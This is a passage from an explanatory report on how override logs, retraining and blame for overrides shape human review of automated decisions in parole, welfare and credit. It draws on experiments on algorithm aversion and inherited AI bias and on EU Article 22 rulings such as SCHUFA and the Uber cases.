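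The first check excludes people serving life sentences, because those sentences never expire. A more basic difficulty is that the board may lawfully consider more than risk. Only about 1 percent of people released after a conviction for second-degree murder were arrested again for a violent offence, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board member who refuses to release someone convicted of murder may expect no new crime but think the punishment has been too short. If a risk tool had recommended release, counting this override as an error by either the tool or the board member would treat a disagreement about punishment as a failed prediction.

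### Retraining on decisions the system has already influenced

An office may want to retrain its system on its reviewers' decisions, because it has a decision for every case but no outcomes for the people it refuses. In the example of 10,000 applications, a new model that learned the attentive reviewer's decisions perfectly would make 490 errors instead of 500. These would be the 300 errors that the reviewer missed and the reviewer's 190 wrong reversals. The model would still score 100 percent if the office tested it against the same decisions. A model that learned from the inattentive reviewer would keep 475 of the original 500 errors, and each would now seem to reflect a human's judgement.

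Reviewers' approvals are poor training data even when the reviewers are competent, because the system helped to produce them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, revised November 2026) treats each case as having several potential decisions: what a person would decide if the system recommended yes, if it recommended no, and if it made no recommendation. The file contains only one of these. A caseworker who would have granted a benefit unaided may refuse it after seeing a proposed refusal. An engineer who then uses "refused" as the correct answer is partly training the system on its own advice.

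McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two better sources of data. Designers can study decisions that people made without advice, to learn where they go wrong and need help, or they can vary the recommendations at random and compare the outcomes. In their online experiment, participants each made 25 choices in an imaginary hiring task, with recommendations from different algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. They did better than people working alone and better than any of the algorithms alone.

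Both methods are harder to use in a public office. Learning from unaided decisions requires an assumption about when people will take advice, and an office whose staff have used a tool for years may have no recent ones to study. Randomising recommendations means giving some caseworkers advice that the office has no reason to think is best for the applicant, which is much more serious for real applicants.

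Training a model on outcomes instead of decisions avoids copying the reviewers' approvals, but the reviewers still determine whose outcomes are visible. Suppose a parole board is prejudiced against one group and releases only its safest-looking members. Those people will then be arrested less often than the people released from other groups. A model trained on the arrests may underestimate the group's risk and favour its members, whereas a model trained on the board's decisions would learn to imitate its prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) shows that a biased selection of cases can reverse the direction of discrimination in this way, but only on the assumption that outcomes are measured without bias. That assumption fails if police are quicker to arrest members of the group for the same behaviour.

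Statisticians have standard ways of correcting for unrepresentative data, such as giving more weight to underrepresented groups. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if a board has never released a certain kind of prisoner, the data include no released prisoners of that kind to give more weight to. They propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions in kinds of cases where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version of this idea in simulations, including some in which the experts shared a bias. Combining consistent decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results in every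 scenario except the one representing the method's failure mode.

This approach is risky where reviewers already use an automated system. Agreement among experts is real evidence when they have examined a case separately, even if they could all share a prejudice. But ten caseworkers who saw the same proposed refusal may agree only because they each accepted it, and agreement would be highest in an office where everyone rubber-stamps.

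### Changing a threshold until reviewers stop objecting

An office can also respond to overrides without retraining the system, by moving the cut-off at which it makes a recommendation. Suppose a fraud tool flags any payment that scores 70 or more, and staff dismiss 120 of the 1,000 flags with scores between 70 and 79. Raising the cut-off to 80 would eliminate all 120 overrides, but also the 880 flags that staff had accepted. If 200 of those payments were fraudulent, nobody would examine them, and the loss would not appear in the log because there would be no flag to override.

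The change could still be sensible. Investigating 1,000 people to find 200 cases of fraud causes the other 800 a good deal of distress, and the office may decide that it isn't worth it. But to decide that, the office needs to know how many flags were correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and it can't learn either from the number of overrides.

Reducing overrides is an especially bad target because offices can reach it without improving the system. Managers could tell reviewers to object less, or make them write a longer justification for each override. Engineers could change the system to imitate what reviewers usually do, which would remove disagreement but preserve every mistake the two have in common. In the example of 10,000 applications, a system changed to match the attentive reviewer's 390 overrides would produce no overrides on the same cases and the same 490 wrong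 decisions.

The log is more useful for choosing what to investigate. If reviewers gave the same reason for 60 of the 390 overrides, such as an income register that is several months out of date, the office can compare the register with recent payslips to see whether they were right. That comparison would also uncover cases in which reviewers accepted the outdated figure, which the log alone cannot show. If reviewers only tick a box marked "system error", an investigator has much less information about what to check.

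### Can mistaken overrides be worth having?

Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, accept that most human overrides are errors but argue that some of these errors are useful. An algorithm has to be updated as the world changes, but if it makes every decision, the office sees outcomes only for the people it approves. Overriding a denial lets the office see an outcome it would otherwise have missed, although it loses one whenever a person overrides a grant.

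Suppose a parole algorithm releases only people whose predicted risk of arrest is below 30 percent. A new employment scheme then halves the risk for people the algorithm rates at 40 percent. The algorithm will keep refusing them, so its decisions will never produce evidence that their risk has fallen. If an official overrides the algorithm and releases 50 of them, even for poor reasons, the office will have 50 outcomes to learn from.

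Copus and colleagues examined this idea with data on parole, credit and law school admissions. In all three settings, simulated human overrides of the algorithm's denials significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. They therefore propose letting people override only denials. They also consider this politically realistic, because the public most wants human oversight when an algorithm denies someone a benefit.

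The claim that most overrides are mistakes fits the bail judges better than the child-protection staff that Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied. But correct overrides can also provide useful data, since correctly overriding a denial reveals an outcome too.

It does depend on how officials choose whom to release. Suppose 1,000 prisoners have the same recorded characteristics and 40 percent of them would be arrested if released. The algorithm refuses them all, but an official releases 100 who have convincing letters from employers, and only 20 of these are arrested. If the data don't include the letters, a retrained model will estimate the risk for the whole group at 20 percent, although it is about 42 percent for the 900 still in prison. An official who chose 100 people at random would have released more who were later arrested, but the estimate would have been much more accurate.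 Under the proposal, skilled officials can therefore produce more misleading data than careless ones if their reasons aren't recorded. Researchers set the rule for overrides in a simulation, but real officials respond to letters, interviews and other things that may never enter the data.

Overrides can provide data that improves predictions, but mistaken ones can harm people, as when an official releases someone who then commits a violent crime. Mistaken overrides in credit and admissions are usually less dangerous, though a borrower who defaults or a student who fails can also end up worse off than if they had been rejected. The improvement in the data would have to be weighed against these harms, and the balance is likely to be more favourable for a small loan than for parole.

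A rule that allowed only lenient overrides would also prevent officials from stopping wrong grants of release. A parole official who learned that a prisoner had recently threatened a former partner would have to let a recommended release go ahead, even if the data didn't include the threat. Officials in criminal justice currently use overrides mostly to be stricter. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers recommended an override in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. US federal probation officers also used most of their overrides to impose closer supervision. The rule would therefore prohibit most of the overrides that officials now make. Officials are most likely to be blamed for the lenient overrides it would still allow, so they might make few of them and produce very little new data.

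The proposal also assumes that the decision that helps the person is the one that produces information. This is true in parole, credit and admissions, where saying yes lets the office see what happens next. It isn't true at a child-protection hotline, where staff learn most about a family by investigating it, and few families would welcome that. The informative overrides there send a social worker to a family with a low score, and Fogliato and colleagues found that staff often had good reason to make them. A rule based on producing data would allow these overrides, while a rule based on sparing people from unfavourable decisions would forbid them.

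*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) similarly proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. People seldom appeal against decisions in their favour, so this would also produce mainly overrides of denials. The choice of cases would depend on who has the confidence, time and help to appeal, as well as on the official's judgement. The new data would still not be representative, and would contain least about people who accept a wrong refusal without appealing.

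### Avola: what the researchers observed and what they feared

Avola, the Dutch rule engine for social assistance, doesn't learn from past decisions, so neither caseworkers' mistakes nor their corrections can enter it through retraining. One-sided outcomes are much less of an obstacle than in parole, because an office can still check whether an applicant it refused met the legal conditions. A municipality could estimate Avola's error rate by having a lawyer re-examine a sample of files.

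The city that de Troya and colleagues studied had no such figure because its impact assessment dismissed errors as too marginal to quantify. The city could not know they were marginal without counting them. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. Based on an interview with a staff member, they think the assessment's lack of detail probably reflects insufficient expertise or resources. They did not interview the developer, which may have its own rigorous tests.

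They then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how Avola could harm people. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal, and maps who controls what and who reports to whom. The analyst then looks for points where a missing or mistaken action could lead to one of those losses. The resulting scenarios are deliberately hypothetical, so they have to be kept separate from the findings from documents and interviews.

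| Part of the process | Found in documents or interviews | Hypothesised by participants or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's review | The public register gives the caseworker the final say | Official records are out of date, and a caseworker who trusts Avola misses the error and refuses a benefit |
| Error figures | The city tracked no error metrics | Outside groups cannot gather enough evidence to challenge Avola in court |
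| Incident reports | Avola shares them with the developer | They may be technical logs with nothing about individual cases |
| Complaints | Staff pass each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case | Nobody pools the complaints, so the developer never hears of a recurring fault |
| Legal tests | The assessment mentions tests before deployment but gives no details | The ombudsman cannot use the assessment to answer a citizen's complaint |

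The hypothesis about complaints matters most for improving the process. De Troya and colleagues say the city may handle complaints one at a time and never analyse them together. They infer this from the missing error metrics and the uncertain content of the incident reports, and they did not observe a repeated fault going unnoticed. They also suggest, equally tentatively, that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola because of time pressure and because they would have to justify the departure to quality-assurance staff. If they are right, the office examines departures from Avola's advice more closely than agreement with it, and so tends to hold reviewers responsible for overrides.

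Overrides could correct individual cases while the fault in the software remains, though nobody has shown that this happened. Suppose Avola misapplies a rule about people who share a home, and caseworkers follow its advice and refuse 12 applicants in a year. Six complain, and a different caseworker reviews each case, overrides the advice and grants the benefit. Each override looks like an isolated disagreement. Unless somebody compares the six files, nobody will ask the developer to correct the error, and the six people who didn't complain will still be without the benefit.

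## How do recorded errors affect later human decisions?

Suppose a benefits office records every override of its software as a "system error" and shows staff the monthly total. A caseworker reads that there were 40 such errors, then opens a file in which the software proposes a refusal. The total may influence the caseworker's decision, even though nobody has checked whether any of the 40 outputs was wrong.

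The most obvious effect is that the caseworker starts to distrust the software's good proposals along with its bad ones. If the office instead counts overrides as staff mistakes, the caseworker will probably stop overriding the software. More slowly, earlier outputs and decisions come to define what a normal case looks like, and people repeat the errors in them even when the software is switched off.

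Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions. None of the experiments described below gave reviewers a log of overrides with unverified error labels, so the effects of such a log have to be inferred.

### Losing trust in a system after seeing it fail

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested what happens when people watch an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how past students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

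Before the paid part of the task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the students' true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and saw the true results. Some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the study from its original data, reports how many chose the model.

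| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65 percent) |
| Their own predictions and the true results | 57 of 90 (63 percent) |
| The model's predictions and the true results | 23 of 90 (26 percent) |
| Both sets of predictions and the true results | 21 of 90 (23 percent) |

The model was the better choice because its paid predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its predictions, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The result was the same in the largest study, which had 1,036 people and used a different task in which participants' errors were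 almost twice as large as the model's.

The 2024 review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* suggests two reasons: people may expect too much of an algorithm at first, and they may doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

An override log could produce more distrust than this experiment did, because it lists only the disputed outputs. Dietvorst's participants saw both good and bad predictions. Someone who reads a log of 390 overrides from 10,000 cases sees 390 alleged errors and none of the 9,610 outputs the reviewer accepted.

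However, the participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, while a caseworker can decide case by case. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them slightly.

Later experiments found weaker reactions to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

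If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents for the most reliable version, 35 for the middle one and 25 for the least reliable, which failed half the time. Participants undervalued the most reliable version and bid only 6 cents less for the least reliable, although the difference in value was 20 cents. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, though, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about their own skill.

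How people react to an error also depends on who normally does the job. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to judge a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. When officers were the established method, participants rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. When algorithms were the established method, the ratings were 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer.

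Most of the change came from harsher judgement of the officer. In an office where software has proposed decisions for years, staff may therefore have become less forgiving of a colleague's errors but no more forgiving of the software's.

The wider evidence on algorithm aversion is mixed. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economic questions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public on a visual task and found that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, more often than they followed incorrect advice. But the study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, which could include people who simply misjudged the image.

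### When a warning makes people more careful

People who hear about a system's errors do not always reject its good advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

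Students who had read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 percent of the ten samples. Those who had read that 80 percent were correct misclassified 20 percent, and those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 percent. The difference between the first group and the uninformed group was statistically significant only for the last five samples. All three groups did about equally well on samples where the AI was right.

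Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing reviewers a recorded error rate. The students took more care but did not become generally distrustful, probably because they could check each recommendation by looking at the picture. Dietvorst's participants could not tell which predictions would be wrong, so they could avoid the model's errors only by not using the model.

In benefit cases, a caseworker who hears that the software often gets incomes wrong can compare the figure with a payslip, but one who hears that it often misjudges whether a jobseeker will find work has no similar record to check. The students also received a roughly accurate error rate, whereas a log that counts every disagreement as an error can give a rate that is far too high or too low.

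### Being counted as wrong

A caseworker who overrides an automated decision will probably react differently if the office records the override as the caseworker's mistake. Caseworkers might lose confidence in their own judgement, or they might still think they were right but stop acting on that judgement.

The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues give little support to the first explanation. People who had seen the errors in their own predictions chose the model no more often than people who had seen no results. In the three studies that compared the model with participants' own predictions, seeing these errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. In the fourth study, the predictions came from another person, and seeing that person's errors did reduce participants' confidence in them. A manager who reads a list of a caseworker's recorded mistakes is also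 judging someone else, and may lose confidence in the caseworker long before the caseworker does.

If confidence holds up this well, reviewers who stop overriding are more likely to be worried about the consequences. The earlier calculation of when an override is safe for a reviewer assumed that the office blames people only for overrides that turn out to be wrong. An office that counts every override as a mistake removes that protection. Let *c* be the chance that the office holds an override against the reviewer, whether or not it was right. As before, *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *a* the chance of blame for a wrong approval, *B* the penalty of being blamed and *E* the burden of explaining an override. Overriding is then the safer choice only when

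*q* > (*c* + *E*/*B*) / *a*.

In the earlier made-up example, the office blamed reviewers for 2 percent of wrong approvals, and explaining an override was a hundredth as bad as being blamed. With those numbers, the threshold passes 100 percent when *c* exceeds 1 percent, meaning that more than one override in a hundred counts against the reviewer. A reviewer who considers only their own position should then never override, even when they can prove that the output is wrong.

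This kind of record discourages correct overrides as much as mistaken ones. If an office punished only the overrides that a separate check had found wrong, it would mainly discourage careless ones.

The evidence for deterrence is indirect. In these experiments, no manager counted how often participants departed from the system's advice. Polish counsellors knew their software recorded changes, but this was only one of several pressures on them.

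### Errors that outlast the system

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used the same tissue task to test whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after its advice stops. In their second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, and half of the people had advice from an AI that was always wrong about the 40/60 samples. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help.

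People advised by the AI got 35 percent of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 18 and 5 percent. The unaided phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

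The researchers suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the AI's mistake as if it were a rule. The result for the evenly split samples fits the second explanation better, because the AI had never given advice on samples like those.

A third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. Those who began with the AI got 37 percent of the 40/60 samples wrong while it was on and 33 percent after it was switched off, which was not a significant improvement. Those who began alone got 7 percent wrong, but this rose to 37 percent once the AI started advising them. Successfully practising on forty samples beforehand did not noticeably protect them. This is some evidence against the idea that child-protection staff caught errors because they had learned the job before the tool arrived, although years of casework are very different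 from a few minutes of sorting pictures.

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58 percent of those who used it said they had noticed errors, as did 81 percent of participants in the third. People can therefore learn a system's errors even when they know it is sometimes wrong.

The 2026 experiments tested whether a warning would help. In the first, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. After the AI was switched off, these students misclassified 7 percent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 19 percent for uninformed students, but the groups did not differ significantly at that stage. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the effect. In a third, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

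The participants were students and online volunteers, and the unaided phase came immediately after the assisted one. But some evidence comes from real work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria.

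### Biases that grow in a loop

A model can also learn a bias from people and then expose them to a stronger version of it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these judgements, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

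New participants then did the task with the network. For each group, they gave a first answer before seeing the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9 percent of the groups more sad. In their first answers, that share rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. To show this, Glickman and Sharot trained it on four sets of labels, three of which leaned towards "more sad" by the same small amount.

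| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100 percent | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with a few switched | 97 percent | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63 percent | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50 percent | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels are random, nothing in a picture helps predict them. The network does best by always giving the more common answer, which is right 53 percent of the time.

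The same thing could happen with caseworkers' decisions. Suppose officials treat one kind of case so inconsistently that nothing in the file predicts the result, but they refuse 53 times in 100. If a model is trained to match their decisions as often as possible and must recommend either granting or refusing, it will recommend refusal in every such case. Reporting a 53 percent chance of refusal would avoid this exaggeration, but the problem would return if an office turned that percentage into a yes or no.

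People who learned from other people did not amplify the bias. After seeing 100 judgements by earlier participants, they called 54.8 percent of new groups more sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53 percent. The experiment cannot show whether they learned the bias from those judgements, because people lean slightly towards "more sad" without any training. If they did, a caseworker who reads a colleague's old files may also pick up that colleague's leanings without strengthening them.

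Evidence since 2024 is mixed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI favoured whichever racial group it favoured. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting errors with those of human forecasters and found that the correlation between their biases fell from 0.87 on questions from before ChatGPT to −0.28 on later ones. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have remained high, although the study notes that the later questions may have been of a different kind.

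### How Rotterdam's past choices guided its investigations

In Rotterdam, earlier officials' decisions influenced whom later officials investigated. Dutch municipalities must periodically re-examine people who receive social assistance, and Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, separate from Avola, to help choose whom to re-examine. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model's history from public documents.

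Dutch municipalities had previously chosen people for re-examination at random, on tips from other residents, or on the judgement of experts. The Rotterdam model's training data came from cases selected by experts. If officials had looked more closely at some groups than others, those groups would have been overrepresented in the data. Journalists later found that the model recommended people from vulnerable backgrounds for re-examination significantly more often than expected, and Buszydlik and colleagues think the selection of the training data was the likely cause. In 2019, 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations started from the model's recommendations, although the model never officially left the pilot stage. The city stopped using it in 2021.

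Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) criticises governments more broadly for training such models on whatever administrative records they already have instead of collecting data for the purpose. An override log is also an administrative record, since offices create it to document decisions, not to measure accuracy.

A model that chooses whom to investigate also limits what an office can learn. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, describe the problem for systems that recommend films or news. Such a system can discover that something it recommended was unwanted, but not that something it left out was wanted. They write the cases that people see as a mixture,

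*p* = (1 − *ε*) *p*<sub>seen</sub> + *ε* *q*,

where *p*<sub>seen</sub> represents cases the system selects, *q* represents an unbiased sample of all cases, and *ε* is the share that comes from the unbiased sample. If *ε* is zero, the system's early mistakes about whom to ignore can last indefinitely. The model launched only 22 percent of Rotterdam's investigations, but *ε* was not therefore 78 percent, because tips and experts' choices are not unbiased samples either.

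The records in the Rotterdam case and the wrongful fraud accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were about people, and labels like these can affect how the next official treats the same person. An override label is attached to an output instead. The next official learns something about the software from it, and it mainly affects other applicants whose cases look similar.

The Rotterdam case is therefore evidence that stored decisions can pass a pattern on to later ones, but it doesn't show that error labels in a log make reviewers distrust a system or defer to it.

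### What trials have left out

Few trials are designed to detect slow changes in reviewers' behaviour. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed whether people's decisions change as they gain experience with the tool.

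Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. The *immediate effect* is the difference assistance makes the first time someone receives it. The *habituation effect* is the further change after they have received it for a long time. The sum of these two is the total effect of using the tool in every case. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it.

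Suppose a tool at first raises correct decisions from 80 to 88 in every 100, but reviewers gradually stop checking and the number falls back to 80. A trial that measured only the total effect after several months would show no difference. In the tissue experiments, the gap between 18 and 5 percent after the AI was switched off is a harmful skilling effect.

In their bail trial, Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing a risk score in one case affected a judge's decisions in later cases. Wang and Baiocchi report that the test found no evidence of this effect but may have been too weak to detect it.

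To show how error labels affect reviewers' decisions, a trial would have to vary the labels, even if it followed reviewers for a year. It would need to give all reviewers the same outputs and files, but tell one group that past overrides were the system's errors, tell a second group that they were staff mistakes, and show a third group only errors that a separate check had confirmed.

### Distrusting the system and approving its output anyway

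Distrust makes a reviewer override more often by raising their estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong, while deterrence makes them override less often by raising how sure they must be before acting. An office can easily produce both effects, and they do not simply cancel out.

Suppose the software is wrong in 10 percent of a certain kind of case, but a caseworker has read so many "system error" entries that they believe it is wrong in 40 percent. In the earlier example, overriding a proposed refusal becomes better for the applicant when the chance of error is above 25 percent. A caseworker acting in good faith will therefore override every refusal of this kind, and nine out of ten of those overrides will be wrong.

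Suppose the office also counts overrides against the caseworker, so they override only when they are at least 95 percent sure the software is wrong. They will approve all of these refusals, even though they believe four in ten are wrong. Nine in ten approvals will be right, but the caseworker will also approve a refusal that a payslip contradicts, which might have an 80 percent chance of being wrong. Their manager may take the low override rate as a sign that staff trust the software.

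Whether distrust or deterrence prevails depends partly on whom the office blames. If overrides appear only in the engineers' error figures, reviewers have nothing to fear and their distrust of the system can grow. If overrides appear in staff appraisals, deterrence will probably prevail, because reviewers can keep quiet about their doubts more easily than they can explain a bad appraisal. If the same override appears in both, reviewers have reason to distrust the system and to hide that distrust, which makes workarounds like those in the Polish job centres more attractive.

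Who sees the log also matters. Reviewers can't lose trust in the software because of entries they never read or hear about. But knowing that a manager can read the log is enough to deter them, so a log that only managers see could discourage overrides without reviewers learning where the software goes wrong.

Learning the true outcome reduces distrust of a model less than one might expect. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every prediction, and most of those who had seen the model's predictions still rejected it. True outcomes should help more when caseworkers are deterred from overriding, because they can defend an override that proves correct. A benefits office can check whether an override was correct by re-examining the file.

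A parole board, by contrast, sees outcomes only for the people it releases. If it logs those outcomes as they become known, only lenient overrides can be proven wrong, and officials who notice this have a reason to stop making them.

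## What does the law count as real human involvement?

European data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, but the restrictions don't apply if a person plays a real part. If a benefits agency lets software refuse applications by itself, it needs specific legal permission and must let applicants ask for a person to review the decision. If a caseworker decides each application with the software's help, the agency avoids these requirements, although ordinary data protection and administrative law still apply.

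An organisation can therefore gain from employing reviewers who do very little. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, described people who get three to five seconds to look over an automated decision, and argued that organisations use them to evade regulation. Judges and regulators have tried to prevent this but have not settled on a single test. Some look at what the reviewer did, and others at how much the automated output influenced the final decision.

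### What Article 22 restricts

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 1978 France barred courts from basing decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. The modern version of this rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has such an effect. Article 22 can apply to software that doesn't use machine learning, including a plain rule engine such as Avola.

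Article 22 permits such a decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Public bodies will usually need such a law, because someone applying for a benefit has no contract with the office and is hardly free to refuse consent if they need the money.

If a single click by an official counted as human involvement, the word "solely" would be easy to get around. In guidelines first adopted in October 2017, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than symbolic. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Neither a trainee who has to accept every output nor an official who cannot understand the output meets this test.

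A senior caseworker who has authority and competence but never opens a file is a harder case. Rijo takes the guidelines to mean that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the caseworker rubber-stamps every score. But someone still has to detect the rubber-stamping, and attention is much harder to document than authority or competence.

### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, looked instead at the influence of the automated output. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights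 secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The lender could not have explained the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no special duty to explain the score, even though it could. The CJEU saw this as "a risk of circumventing Article 22". It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

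The court also described the score as playing "a determining role" in the granting of credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court did not ask how long bank employees spent on each application or whether they were competent. If a low score almost always led to refusal, the score could fall under Article 22 even if a bank clerk studied every file for half an hour.

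The judgment leaves a lot of room for argument. "Draws strongly" could describe a caseworker who gives a score a lot of weight alongside payslips and an interview, whereas "a determining role" suggests that the score normally decides the outcome. The court set no percentage threshold, so lawyers could easily disagree about a tool that officials follow 70 percent of the time, as judges did in the bail trial by Imai and colleagues.

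The court's reasoning also relied partly on there being three parties: the woman, the agency and the lender. A municipality that runs its own software holds both the output and the applicant's file, so it cannot send the applicant to a separate company for an explanation. Its lawyers could argue that the SCHUFA ruling therefore does not apply. An applicant could answer that a score can determine the result no matter who calculated it. The ruling fits more closely where one public body scores people and another acts on the scores.

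The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, even though it is worded as a right. It applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which protects people who never learn that software played a part. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. Any national law that authorises automated decisions must require measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, and must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

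### Two reviewers at Uber

A dispute between Uber and its drivers produced the most detailed ruling on the quality of human review. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, these employees were to consider facts beyond the software's information.

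The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's review process as "meaningful human intervention". De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and two employees had to agree.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that the human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". That translation comes from Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had described its procedure but not explained how the employees influenced these particular decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.

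The fourth driver lost. Uber said that staff had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court considered this enough to make human intervention plausible. An interviewer can ignore what a driver says, so the interview did not prove that anyone reconsidered the case. But it gave the reviewers a chance to learn information the software didn't have. Child-protection staff and the better bail judges also seem to have done well when they had that chance.

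The court also held that people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is solely automated. The three successful drivers were therefore entitled to learn which factors counted and roughly how much, in enough detail to understand the reasons, but the fourth driver was not. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

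Under the narrow reading, a driver has a right to know how the software works only if the human review was a formality, but may need that information to show that it was one.

Uber also argued that its fraud checks were trade secrets, but the appeal court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. The CJEU went further in a separate case on 27 February 2025. Under that ruling, Rijo reports, companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of secrecy to a court or regulator. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union, the district court confirmed in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation.

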